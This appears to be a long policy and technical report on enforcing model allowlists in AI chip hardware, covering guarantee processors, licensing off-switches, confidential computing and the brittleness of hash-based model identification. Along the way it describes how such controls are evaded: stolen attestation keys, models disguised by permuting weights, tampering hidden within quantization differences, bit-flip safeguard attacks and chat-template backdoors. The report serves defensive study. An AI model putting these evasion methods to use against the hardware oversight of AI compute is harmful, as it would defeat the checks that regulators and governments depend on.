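| Driver | Software on the owner's own server | Yes | A software update |
| Chip firmware | The signature check at start-up | Only with suitable access to memory | An update signed by the chip maker |
| Separate guarantee processor | A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure | Yes, as they enter the enclosure | New hardware, possibly added to existing chips |
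| Thousands of small blocks on the chip | Most of the blocks, without damaging the chip | No | A new generation of chips |

Putting the check in the driver would be the quickest option and the weakest. The 2026 forum post proposed something similar when it suggested CUDA. Nvidia has published the source code of part of its driver, so if the check were in that part, an owner could delete the check and compile a new version. Confidential computing would reveal the change to anyone who asked for a report, but the altered driver would still work.

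Firmware is harder to replace because the chip rejects versions without the maker's signature. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to update existing chips so that they need occasional authorization to keep working. They also warn that outsiders would struggle to audit a proprietary chip's firmware, and that an attacker might disrupt the signature check with a sudden, well-timed change in voltage.

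The separate processor is the central idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, an open-source computer that inspects all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper detector wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner doesn't install it.

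This arrangement suits an allowlist because all the weights have to enter the enclosure. The guarantee processor could hash them on the way in and block them if the root had no signature. It wouldn't have to rely on the AI chip's own security, which matters to a government that doesn't trust the chip's designer. It would still have to distinguish weights from other data, and the disguised model is as much of a problem here as on the chip.

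Petrie and Aarne consider ways to add a guarantee processor to existing hardware. One is to replace the network card, through which a chip exchanges data with other servers. Another is to plug a device into a spare slot and let it read the AI chip's memory directly. But a skilled attacker might feed the device false readings, and Nvidia's confidential mode, a security feature, currently blocks outside devices from reading that memory.

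Building the processor into the AI chip would be more secure but take much longer. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the chip makers start. Even then, the older chips could still run many models.

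### Permits that run out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block performs some simple but essential job, such as sending data left or right, and stops when its permission runs out. This is offline licensing inside the chip, and it works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
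2. The block generates a nonce, and the chip's owner forwards it to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce, and the owner returns it to the block.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and increases the allowance.
5. Every operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working.

An attacker who disables a single block gains almost nothing, since the others still spoil the computation. The blocks in the main design hold no secrets to steal, because checking a license requires only a public key. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

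The blocks check that somebody has permission to use the chip, but they cannot identify a model. A company with a valid license could run any weights until the allowance ran out.

Baker and colleagues would make the license depend on the model by combining it with workload certificates, which are signed statements from the chip about what it ran, for example that a certain model produced a certain output. The chip sends its certificates to the verifier, who signs a new license only if they show no violations. Under an allowlist, the certificates would contain the root hash of every model the chip had loaded, and the verifier would refuse to sign a new license if any of those hashes were not on the list.

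The company might run an unlisted model and delete the certificate. Licensing makes this harder, because the chip can require a signed receipt for its certificates before it continues. The chip could also count the certificates it issues and store the count where the owner can't edit it. A third method is to compare the certificates with the computing time available. A company with 1,000 chips running around the clock should produce certificates for 24,000 chip-hours a day, so if they add up to only 22,000, the company needs to explain the missing 2,000.

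With this kind of license, the chip stops only when the license expires, so a company that loads a forbidden model just after renewing a three-day license can use the model for up to three days. Shorter licenses would reduce the damage but make an outage at the authorizer more dangerous. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that there is time to restore a broken connection. As with detection, the penalty would deter a government more than a criminal who needs the model for only an afternoon.

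Licensing also creates much more work for the holder of the signing key than an allowlist, which requires signing each model only once. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licenses a day. At those figures, the authorizer would have to sign 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second.

States might object to a license that a rival could refuse to renew. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a few of the prover's own chips grant the licenses and the verifier watches all communication with them. The verifier would know about every license but couldn't block any of them.

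### Eight chips running one model

Each chip in the company's server holds only an eighth of the model, but a hash tree lets it check that part against the signed root. The eight chips also have to confirm that they are all using the same root and that each holds the right part. Otherwise the company could combine pieces of approved models into an unapproved one, and every piece would pass its check.

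The company could also connect chips that have the check to chips that don't. Baker and colleagues point out that the unchecked chips could then exchange data without recording it, or a compromised CPU could send unrecorded instructions to a chip that has the check. They propose that each chip require a certificate, signed by the verifier, from every other chip in the cluster. Alternatively, the CPU in charge could list the chips' identities in its workload certificates, which would reveal any additions or omissions. Encryption or occasional fresh challenges would stop the company from swapping a chip after the chips have identified themselves.

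Some of this hardware exists because AI companies want to protect their models from spies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting weights against the most capable governments, calls for encrypted links between accelerators and an identity key in each one. It also calls for accelerators to verify a signature on all code, including the small programs that carry out individual calculations, before running it. This goes well beyond current products. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, code verification depends on the CPU.

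### What runs today

The most advanced commercial use of these tools is the private AI cloud, a service that runs models in a sealed environment so that not even the provider can read customers' conversations. As *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains, the weights can also stay encrypted until they are inside that environment. To steal the weights, a thief would then have to break the same protections that guard the conversations.

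*OpenPcc* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and Apple have produced their own designs. It says that outsiders can't easily verify Google's design because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program, and that Anthropic's paper describes an approach but provides no system that anyone could deploy.

The Canadian company Cohere added an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the model runs in a confidential virtual machine with protected GPUs, and an outside service from Intel checks the attestation. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data.

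These services show that companies can run large models on attested hardware, but they protect against a different opponent than an allowlist must. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the threats that its protection for confidential models covers, such as an administrator reading the memory or stealing unencrypted weights from a disk. The protection does not cover a malicious virtual machine supplied by the model provider or flaws in the inference program. Those are the main dangers under an allowlist, because the company that owns the server also chooses the virtual machine and the program.

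In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that lets a developer decide which systems can decrypt its weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, that it "protects the model from the customer". The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the approved serving programs by their hashes. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains how a server gets the key:

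1. The server contacts a key broker, which sends it a challenge that works only once.
2. The server returns attestation evidence that includes the challenge, the hash of its serving program and a temporary public key.
3. The broker checks the signatures, compares the hash with the manifest and makes sure that nobody has revoked the approval.
4. The broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so only that server can read it.

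The temporary key prevents an impostor from obtaining the model key by forwarding an honest server's evidence. The server must also renew its authorization regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase the model key. This is similar to offline licensing, except that when the authorization lapses, the server loses access to one model and the chip keeps working.

OPAQUE's public demonstration tests the logic but not the hardware. In Siddique's run, the broker released a key for the approved program and refused it for a modified one, but the evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the program loaded no weights. The 91 accompanying tests passed without verifying any GPU's cryptographic evidence. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Pogorelec adds that no one can tell from a valid signature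 whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware.

WCM protects a model's weights but doesn't stop the chip from running other models. An authority could reuse the exchange to restrict chips to approved models by encrypting every approved model and making chips reject weights that arrive without a key from a recognized broker. Making chips reject those weights is the hard part, and WCM isn't designed to do it.

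### What it costs to run

Confidential computing doesn't have to slow a chip down much. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four B200s and about 3% on eight. On a single chip with well-tuned software, the loss was under 1%. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13%, because the chips exchange far more data and have to encrypt all of it.

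Badly configured software lost 30 to 40% of its speed. The chip still does arithmetic at full speed, but each instruction from the CPU has to pass through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second. In a test that sent 181 instructions per step, the protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one reduced this to 1.04 times as long.

These figures cover encryption and isolation but not start-up or attestation. An allowlist would also add the time needed to hash the weights and perform any continuous checks while the model runs. For a large model that stays loaded for days, the total slowdown could plausibly remain at a few percent. The slowdown would be greater for customers who train models, and those who rely on unusual or poorly tuned software could lose a third of their speed.

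## How far the hardware check can be trusted

The owner of a chip with an allowlist has physical possession of it and may want the check to fail. In confidential computing, the same party rarely has both the hardware and a motive to break its protection. When a hospital rents a server, the cloud company has the hardware but little reason to break into it, because losing customers' trust would probably cost more than the records are worth. The hospital wants the protection to work. Under an allowlist, there may be nobody in the building who wants the check to work, and the owner can spend months trying to defeat it in private and practice on spare chips.

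Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI chips (the lists of attacks that a product should resist) exclude physical attacks, so manufacturers don't promise to withstand them. Researchers often exclude them too. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system for proving properties of AI models to outsiders, which is close to what an allowlist needs. Its designers assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware, or even swaps one GPU for another.

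### What a thief can do with a chip's key

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had defeated the confidential computing protections of current server processors. They extracted attestation keys from commercial hardware. SecurityWeek reports that the physical attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same view.

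A signature made with a stolen key passes the verifier's test, because the test shows only which key signed a message, not which machine used the key. If a company copies the key from one of its chips to a laptop, the laptop can sign the verifier's nonce together with the hash of an approved model while the chip runs any model the company likes. Sending nonces more often doesn't help, because the laptop can sign those too.

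To notice the theft, the verifier needs some other evidence, such as one chip's identity turning up in two places or an inspector finding that somebody has opened the chip. (If a thief stole the authority's approval key instead, the thief could approve any model for every chip.)

The damage also depends on how many chips share a secret. If each chip has its own key, a thief who steals it can impersonate only that chip. In March 2025 Google researchers disclosed a flaw in how five generations of AMD processors checked updates to their built-in code. According to Intel's yearly security report (2026), the processors shared a secret key, and an attacker could forge updates that they would accept as AMD's.

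### Why chips keep having flaws

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough for verification between states. The track record of such features is mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

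Intel's newer figures cover firmware from 2023 to 2025. In confidential computing firmware, AMD reported 55 vulnerabilities and Intel 31. (This 55 is separate from the earlier count of 55.) In root-of-trust firmware, AMD reported 85 and Intel 12. The companies found 146 of these 183 vulnerabilities themselves.

Intel published these figures to compare itself favorably with a rival, and they leave out Nvidia. They are also a poor measure of safety, because a company that searches harder finds more flaws, and nobody can count the flaws that haven't been found. In 2024, outside researchers disclosed an AMD flaw that affected processors going back to 2006.

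Part of the problem is how companies look for flaws. Experts told Baker and colleagues that chip makers rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia said it had no bug bounty program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programs seldom offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A way to run any model on a whole country's chips would presumably be worth far more to a government.

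One expert said it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. The problem is worse when the same chip both runs the model and checks it, because improving the check can delay the entire product.

When the check is between rival governments, the verifier may not trust the companies that designed and made the chip, or the site where it runs. Cameras could watch the site, but a malicious circuit added at the factory is harder to deal with. O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips become more complex, it gets harder for attackers to find the security circuits, but also harder for defenders to find malicious ones.

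Finally, some flaws are permanent because a maker can update much of a chip's firmware, but not its circuits or the start-up code in read-only memory. Every later check depends on that code, so a flaw in it could undermine all of them until the owner replaces the chip. Such a flaw could affect millions of chips.

Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms, especially complex ones, will probably have irreparable flaws that let people bypass them, though they say existing mechanisms might turn out to be secure enough. An allowlist is fairly complex because the chip has to recognize weights as well as check a signature.

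### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

People sometimes call hardware tamper-proof when they mean something weaker. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four kinds of protection:

- Tamper-proof hardware withstands every relevant attacker, given their skills and budgets.
- Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some of those attackers but not all.
- Tamper-evident hardware doesn't prevent an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that one has happened.
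- Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack it detects, for example by deleting its keys.

By these definitions, the same chip could be tamper-proof against bank robbers and only tamper-resistant against an intelligence agency.

A tamper-evident seal is useful only if someone inspects it and the owner has something to lose. Both conditions hold for a data center under an inspection treaty or a cloud company subject to audits, so tamper evidence can support an agreement between governments or a ban that mainly binds companies. They don't hold for a criminal with a chip at home, so the chip itself has to resist tampering if it is to keep criminals from running open models without their safeguards.

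Seals also can't reveal a malicious circuit present before the factory sealed the chip. To detect one, Baker and colleagues want a way to scan finished chips and confirm that they match the published design. They list this as an open research problem.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the engineer Samar Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties, following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A government with a semiconductor laboratory could realistically defeat the protection on one chip, but doing the same to thousands would be economically implausible. Ansari considers a backdoor in an entire production run the more serious threat from governments.

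The argument works well for limits on training, which takes thousands of chips. It is weaker for an allowlist, because one altered chip can run gpt-oss-120b and about eighteen can hold Kimi K3. A government would still have to alter a great many chips to offer a secret model to millions of users, but not to provide one to a small team of hackers.

### How ready the parts are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. Those rated "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research, and those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The 20 include most of the parts a model allowlist would need, but not the allowlist itself.

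| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation, building on commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists a government with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Proof of what an AI chip ran, using confidential computing | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure (FlexHEG) | Requires R&D |
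| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licenses that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic approval of a training run by several parties | Speculative |

The parts that could block a model the chip's owner wants to run all still require research. Only inspection is ready, and it can't block a model.

Ansari gave confidential computing a low rating partly because it didn't yet support work spread across several GPUs. That reason is out of date because on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, confidential computing also encrypts the links between GPUs, as Asad and Grunseid describe. This change doesn't address physical attacks.

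Ansari also doubts that the off-switch blocks in Petrie's design can be as small as planned. At 40,000 transistors each, they seem to have little room for the defenses that smartcards and payment terminals have needed against attackers who take measurements from a chip or disturb its operation.

### Ways to strengthen the hardware

Phones show that hardware security can improve. In the early to mid-2010s, people commonly "jailbroke" their iPhones, getting around secure boot to install software that Apple hadn't approved. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose operating system was several years out of date, according to a passage from CNAS that Baker and colleagues quote. Methods that people keep secret may still work on newer versions. Apple's customers also mostly wanted its updates, whereas somebody who has found a way around an allowlist would refuse an update that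 blocks it, unless the chip stops working without the update.

Many of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed favored dedicated security modules, parts of a chip that handle only security and are therefore simpler to protect. Nvidia's GPUs lack one and use a processor with broader duties. One expert was less optimistic and said security researchers had broken the guarantees of every such module they had managed to obtain.

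The makers of a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, as in FlexHEG, would not have to trade security for speed. But engineers developed much of the existing tamper protection for small, low-power devices such as smartcards. According to O'Gara and colleagues, an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so the enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians can't easily repair what is inside, and a tamper detector that loses power during shipping may miss an attack.

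One design avoids the power problem by deriving the secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Cutting the enclosure open changes those variations, so the device can no longer produce the key.

False alarms could be expensive. Suppose a data center has 10,000 enclosures and each gives one false alarm every ten years. That would be about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm destroyed the chip, the data center would lose a tenth of its chips each year.

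Inspections can make up for some weaknesses in the chip. Scher and colleagues think that reasonable assurance would probably take some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors on site. They note that the IAEA already uses round-the-clock surveillance alongside its inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge a combination of this kind sufficient to prevent violations at monitored sites, partly because inspectors who remain uncertain can have the power cut to the whole building. (That is a much blunter tool than refusing one model.)

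### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical redesign called a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and perform all the computation on them inside. It would have no operating system, driver or general-purpose instructions. Users could send in a prompt and get an answer back, but do little else. The weights would go into memory that can be written only once, separate from the memory for inputs and results. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations.

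Gekker and colleagues want the module to prevent theft, but the design would also suit an allowlist. Weights could enter the device by only one route, where it could check the authority's signature, so it would be harder to disguise a model as other data. An attacker would also have much less software to search for flaws. But customers could no longer program the chip freely, and a module that only runs models couldn't train them.

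A complete module is probably several years from production. Today's dedicated security modules contain relatively simple cryptographic circuits, but this one would have to enclose what is effectively a full GPU. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, offers a starting point, but it wasn't explicitly designed to stop attacks by governments. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop protection at that level. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

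### Who would be deterred

A check that people can break may still deter them if breaking it is expensive or risky. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale with three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial one, they spend a lot and don't care whether they are discovered.

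A government that wants to keep a treaty alive while cheating on it is covertly adversarial. Suppose it declares 100,000 chips and alters 1,000 of them to run a secret model. Inspectors then examine 300 chips at random. If every altered chip shows signs of tampering, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Even if only half the altered chips show any sign, inspectors have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. That risk can deter a government with a lot to lose, even though the hardware is imperfect. But if the government alters only eight chips, inspectors have about a 2% chance of finding one. They will also miss chips at a site they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s.

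Deterrence also ends if the government leaves the treaty and expels the inspectors. The chips' protections alone would then have to withstand open attack by a national laboratory, and no hardware available today could be relied on to do that.

A criminal acting alone doesn't fit any of the three settings, having little money but also little fear of discovery. The protection then depends entirely on how hard the chip is to break. Few criminals could break it themselves, but a skilled group could sell them unlocked AI chips, much as most people who jailbroke an iPhone used a tool that somebody else had written. The hardware check would then only make criminals pay extra for an unlocked chip.

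The check is much stronger on rented chips. A criminal who rents a server never touches the hardware and has to attack it through software, which confidential computing tries to prevent. The cloud company has physical access, but it risks losing its customers and its business if an inspector finds a broken seal.

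## Identifying a model by its hash, and why small changes matter

Even a chip that nobody can break needs a way to check whether a file is an approved model. The simplest way is to hash the file and look for that hash on the signed list. This works for exact copies, but many people who run open models use modified versions.

### One bit of one weight

Imagine a model with a single weight, which multiplies its input by that weight. The file stores the weight in one byte, as a whole number of hundredths. If the byte is 98, the weight is 0.98, and the model turns an input of 5 into 4.90. Flipping the byte's last bit makes it 99, and the answer becomes 4.95. The SHA-256 hashes of the two one-byte files begin like this:

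- 98: 3e23e816 0039594a
- 99: 2e7d2c03 a9507ae2

The full hashes differ in 120 of their 256 bits, an example of the avalanche effect. Wolfram's *Demonstrate the Avalanche Effect of a Hash Function* explains that flipping one input bit should change half the output bits on average.

The edit changes the answer by about 1% in a model with one weight, but a one-bit change to a typical weight would be practically impossible to notice in a model the size of gpt-oss-120b. Much larger changes can be just as harmless. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) compared two copies of a small Qwen model that differed in about one weight in 450. The copies scored 10.750 and 10.744 on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). That difference could easily be chance.

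### Other changes that leave the answers alone

Developers often publish weights in the Safetensors format, while people who run models on their own computers often want GGUF, the format used by the free program llama.cpp. Converting a file from one format to the other changes its bytes and hash, even when every weight stays the same. Two GGUF files with identical weights can also have different hashes. For example, llama.cpp's quantizing tool can record the path of the user's calibration file in the GGUF file, so renaming a folder can change the hash.

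A designer could avoid that problem by hashing only the weights. But the rest of the file can also affect what the model does. For example, it includes the chat template, the standard text that the software puts around each message. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that hide a backdoor in the template and leave the weights untouched.

Quantization changes far more bytes, and there are many ways to do it. One publisher offers a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights in 23 quantized versions, each with its own hash.

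You can also rearrange a model's internal units without changing what it computes. Suppose a model has one input and two hidden units, which are the processing units between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies that by a second weight. The model's output is the sum of the two units' results.

| Version | Weights into the two units | Weights out of the two units | Output when the input is 1 |
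|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 2×4 + 3×5 = 23 |
| Units swapped | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 | 3×5 + 2×4 = 23 |
| First unit rescaled | 4 and 3 | 2 and 5 | 4×2 + 3×5 = 23 |

The three versions agree on every other input too. For a whole layer, let W₁ be the weights into the hidden units, W₂ the weights out of them, and σ the operation that each unit applies to its own value. If P is a matrix that reorders the units and Pᵀ is its reverse, then

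W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x)

*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the general version, which reorders every hidden layer at once.

Whether rescaling works depends on the operation σ. It works for ReLU, the rule in the example that replaces negative numbers with zero, because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for any positive a (*Beyond Scalar Probes*, 2026). According to *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), it doesn't work for GELU, a smoother rule that many language models use.

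But language models also contain attention layers, which move information between words, and these allow even more freedom. In each one, the software multiplies by a grid of weights W_V and later by another, W_O, with no σ in between. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that replacing W_V with W_V R and W_O with R⁻¹W_O leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix R. There are infinitely many such matrices. (On a real computer, rounding causes tiny differences. Thakur and Khoury counted a disguised copy as equivalent if its outputs moved by no more than 0.0001.)

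These edits need no training and almost no computation. They also have a legitimate use in watermarking. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses them to make copies of a model that work identically but each carry a hidden identifier. A developer could give every customer a different copy and trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. Under an exact-match allowlist, each copy would need its own approval.

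### The same edit against a ban list and an allowlist

Security teams have long known that bans on specific files are easy to evade. RFC Editor's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), a guide for network defenders, describes hashes as precise but fragile. If an attacker recompiles a malicious program or makes some other trivial change, the hash will no longer match.

This is even easier with models. If an authority banned Kimi K3 by its hash, anyone with a copy could swap two hidden units and get a file whose hash wasn't on the list. The authority could add the new hash, but it could never list every possible one, because a single layer with 4,096 hidden units can be ordered in 4,096! ways, a number with about 13,000 digits.

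Swapping units in a model doesn't get it past an allowlist, because the altered file's hash would still have to match that of an approved file. The hash check instead blocks honest users who change a file for legitimate reasons. If a hospital converts an approved model to GGUF, the chip will reject the new file even though the model gives the same answers.

So an exact-match allowlist is strict but brittle. Many organizations already use allowlists for ordinary programs, and *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) explains how to plan one. Brittleness matters less for those programs because a software company can ship the same file to millions of customers, who have little reason to alter it, whereas people alter models all the time.

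An obvious remedy is to accept files that are close enough to an approved one, but an attacker can use whatever room the tolerance leaves. A rule that allowed 100 changed bits in a 65-gigabyte file would sound very strict. Yet Liu and Tsai cite an attack that gets around language models' safeguards by flipping at most 25 well-chosen bits. (Some hashes tolerate much more, such as the one that Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, designed to recognize pirated models even after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is also how people remove safeguards.)

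### What model signatures cover today

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
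2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.
3. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files, and compares the results with the manifest.

The signature is a separate file, so publishers can sign a model without changing it. They can use a key they already have or Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the system issues a certificate tied to the signer's identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a log, which makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name without anyone noticing.

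Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has adopted the standard too. Using the signatures is voluntary. If somebody has altered a model, the checking tool reports an error, but the user can still run the model.

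*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, describes several kinds of claim that a signature can support. The signer may claim only that these are the files it signed. It may also claim that the model was produced from certain data by a certain process, or that it has some property, such as a test score. Any of these claims could be false even if the signature is valid. The coalition adds that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

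Approval under an allowlist would mean that a model had met the authority's standard, which Nvidia's signatures don't show. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as its example, and the signature shows only that Nvidia published those files.

### How many popular models can outsiders check?

People who run a model on their own computer usually run a quantized copy that someone other than the developer made. The developer's signature doesn't cover that copy, so users need other evidence that it is a faithful conversion. The best evidence would be getting the same file when the conversion is repeated. Programmers already check software this way, using reproducible builds. In Debian, a version of Linux, more than 96% of packages come out identical when someone rebuilds them.

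Liu and Tsai tested how close quantized models come to that standard. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each and checked whether outsiders could find four things:

- the original weights
- the version of the quantizing software
- the calibration data, if the publisher used any, which tells the software which weights matter most
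- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings that produced the quantizing software

None of the 198 files disclosed all four, but this is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a file could pass only if the publisher described the environment somewhere else. Liu and Tsai searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for each model, and found 19 that named the llama.cpp release but none that gave the full environment. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198 files.

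The result therefore concerns what publishers write down. Liu and Tsai found no sign that anyone had tampered with the files. They also don't claim that the files are impossible to reproduce, and they reproduced several themselves.

For that trial, Liu and Tsai chose four Qwen repositories from a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository had a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file. Using only the model cards, they could reproduce just one of the eight files, because the cards were missing two things.

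The first was the detailed recipe. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard 4-bit conversion, but the publisher had kept some parts of the newer models at higher precision. The model card didn't mention this, though anyone can read each part's precision from the finished file.

The other was a compiler setting that controls how the computer rounds. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.10. If it rounds only after the subtraction, it gets 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09. Quantizing software chooses a scale for each small block of weights, and when two scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one it picks, and therefore the numbers in that block. By default, the software took one approach on an Apple computer and the other on a Linux machine with a standard PC processor.

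With the recipe and the setting supplied, seven of the eight files were bit-for-bit identical on the PC processor, and five were on the Apple computer. Two of the three failures on the Apple computer were trivial, because the files stored blocks of zeros differently but contained the same numbers. The one file that failed on both machines came from an older release of llama.cpp whose output also depends on the exact instructions the processor supports. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations for that file but didn't find the one the publisher had used.

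Liu and Tsai also recomputed one model's calibration data from the same text the publisher had used, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000, but quantizing with the new data changed 141 of the 335 grids of numbers in the model. An outsider therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file to reproduce the quantized model exactly.

### How much tampering can hide in honest differences

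If two honest conversions can differ, a verifier who finds a mismatch doesn't know whether someone cheated. Liu and Tsai measured how well statistics could separate honest differences from tampering. In the 4-bit model they studied, the rounding setting affected 0.22% of the weights and moved most of them only slightly. Tampering with a 4-bit number moves a weight by at least one full step, typically about 20 times as far as the rounding setting does. A verifier can therefore look for tampering by counting the weights that have moved a long way.

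This catches tampering only above a threshold, which rises with the number of build environments the verifier has to allow for. A verifier who doesn't know which environment the publisher used has to allow for the differences among all the plausible ones. For the environments in the study, the test reliably caught random tampering once it reached about 0.2% of the weights, so an attacker could hide about 2 million edits among the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights. If the verifier knew the environment but couldn't copy it, the attacker could hide only about 200,000.

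The 0.2% figure applies to edits scattered at random, and a careful attacker would do much better. Liu and Tsai made very small changes to the weights for a single word, each too small for the test to count. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the test did not detect the change. The same method failed on "two plus two equals", but the first result shows that a verifier can't assume that a small difference is harmless.

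### Why signing the converted file isn't enough

A signature from whoever makes a quantized copy does not prove that the copy was made faithfully from the approved model. Suppose the authority approves a model, and a small company converts it to 4 bits, plants a backdoor while doing so, and signs the result. The company's signature is valid, but it proves only that the company published the file.

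The two hashes can't show whether the quantized file is an honest conversion of the original, because nobody can calculate the quantized file's hash from the original's. To check, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. If honest conversions can produce different files, there is no single correct hash to compare with.

An allowlist that accepted converters' signatures would require as much trust in every converter as in the authority itself. Accepting only the authority's signature would avoid this, but the authority would need a way to check the converted files before signing them.

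### Fixed conversions, or a signature for every format

Liu and Tsai propose making the conversion reproducible. The converter would sign a manifest that identifies the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the software version and the build settings. Independent groups would repeat the conversion and report in a public log whether their file matched. An authority could then sign the converted file once enough groups had confirmed a match.

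Fixing the rounding takes almost no effort. In the newest release that Liu and Tsai compared, one compiler setting made the Apple and PC versions identical in all four formats they tested. It had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they checked, but as of September 2026 llama.cpp hadn't made it the default. Other obstacles are larger. Publishers would have to release their calibration files, each new version of the quantizing software would need checking, and some older files might never be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tested only conversions that run on ordinary processors, and they warn that GPU methods may not give the same result every time.

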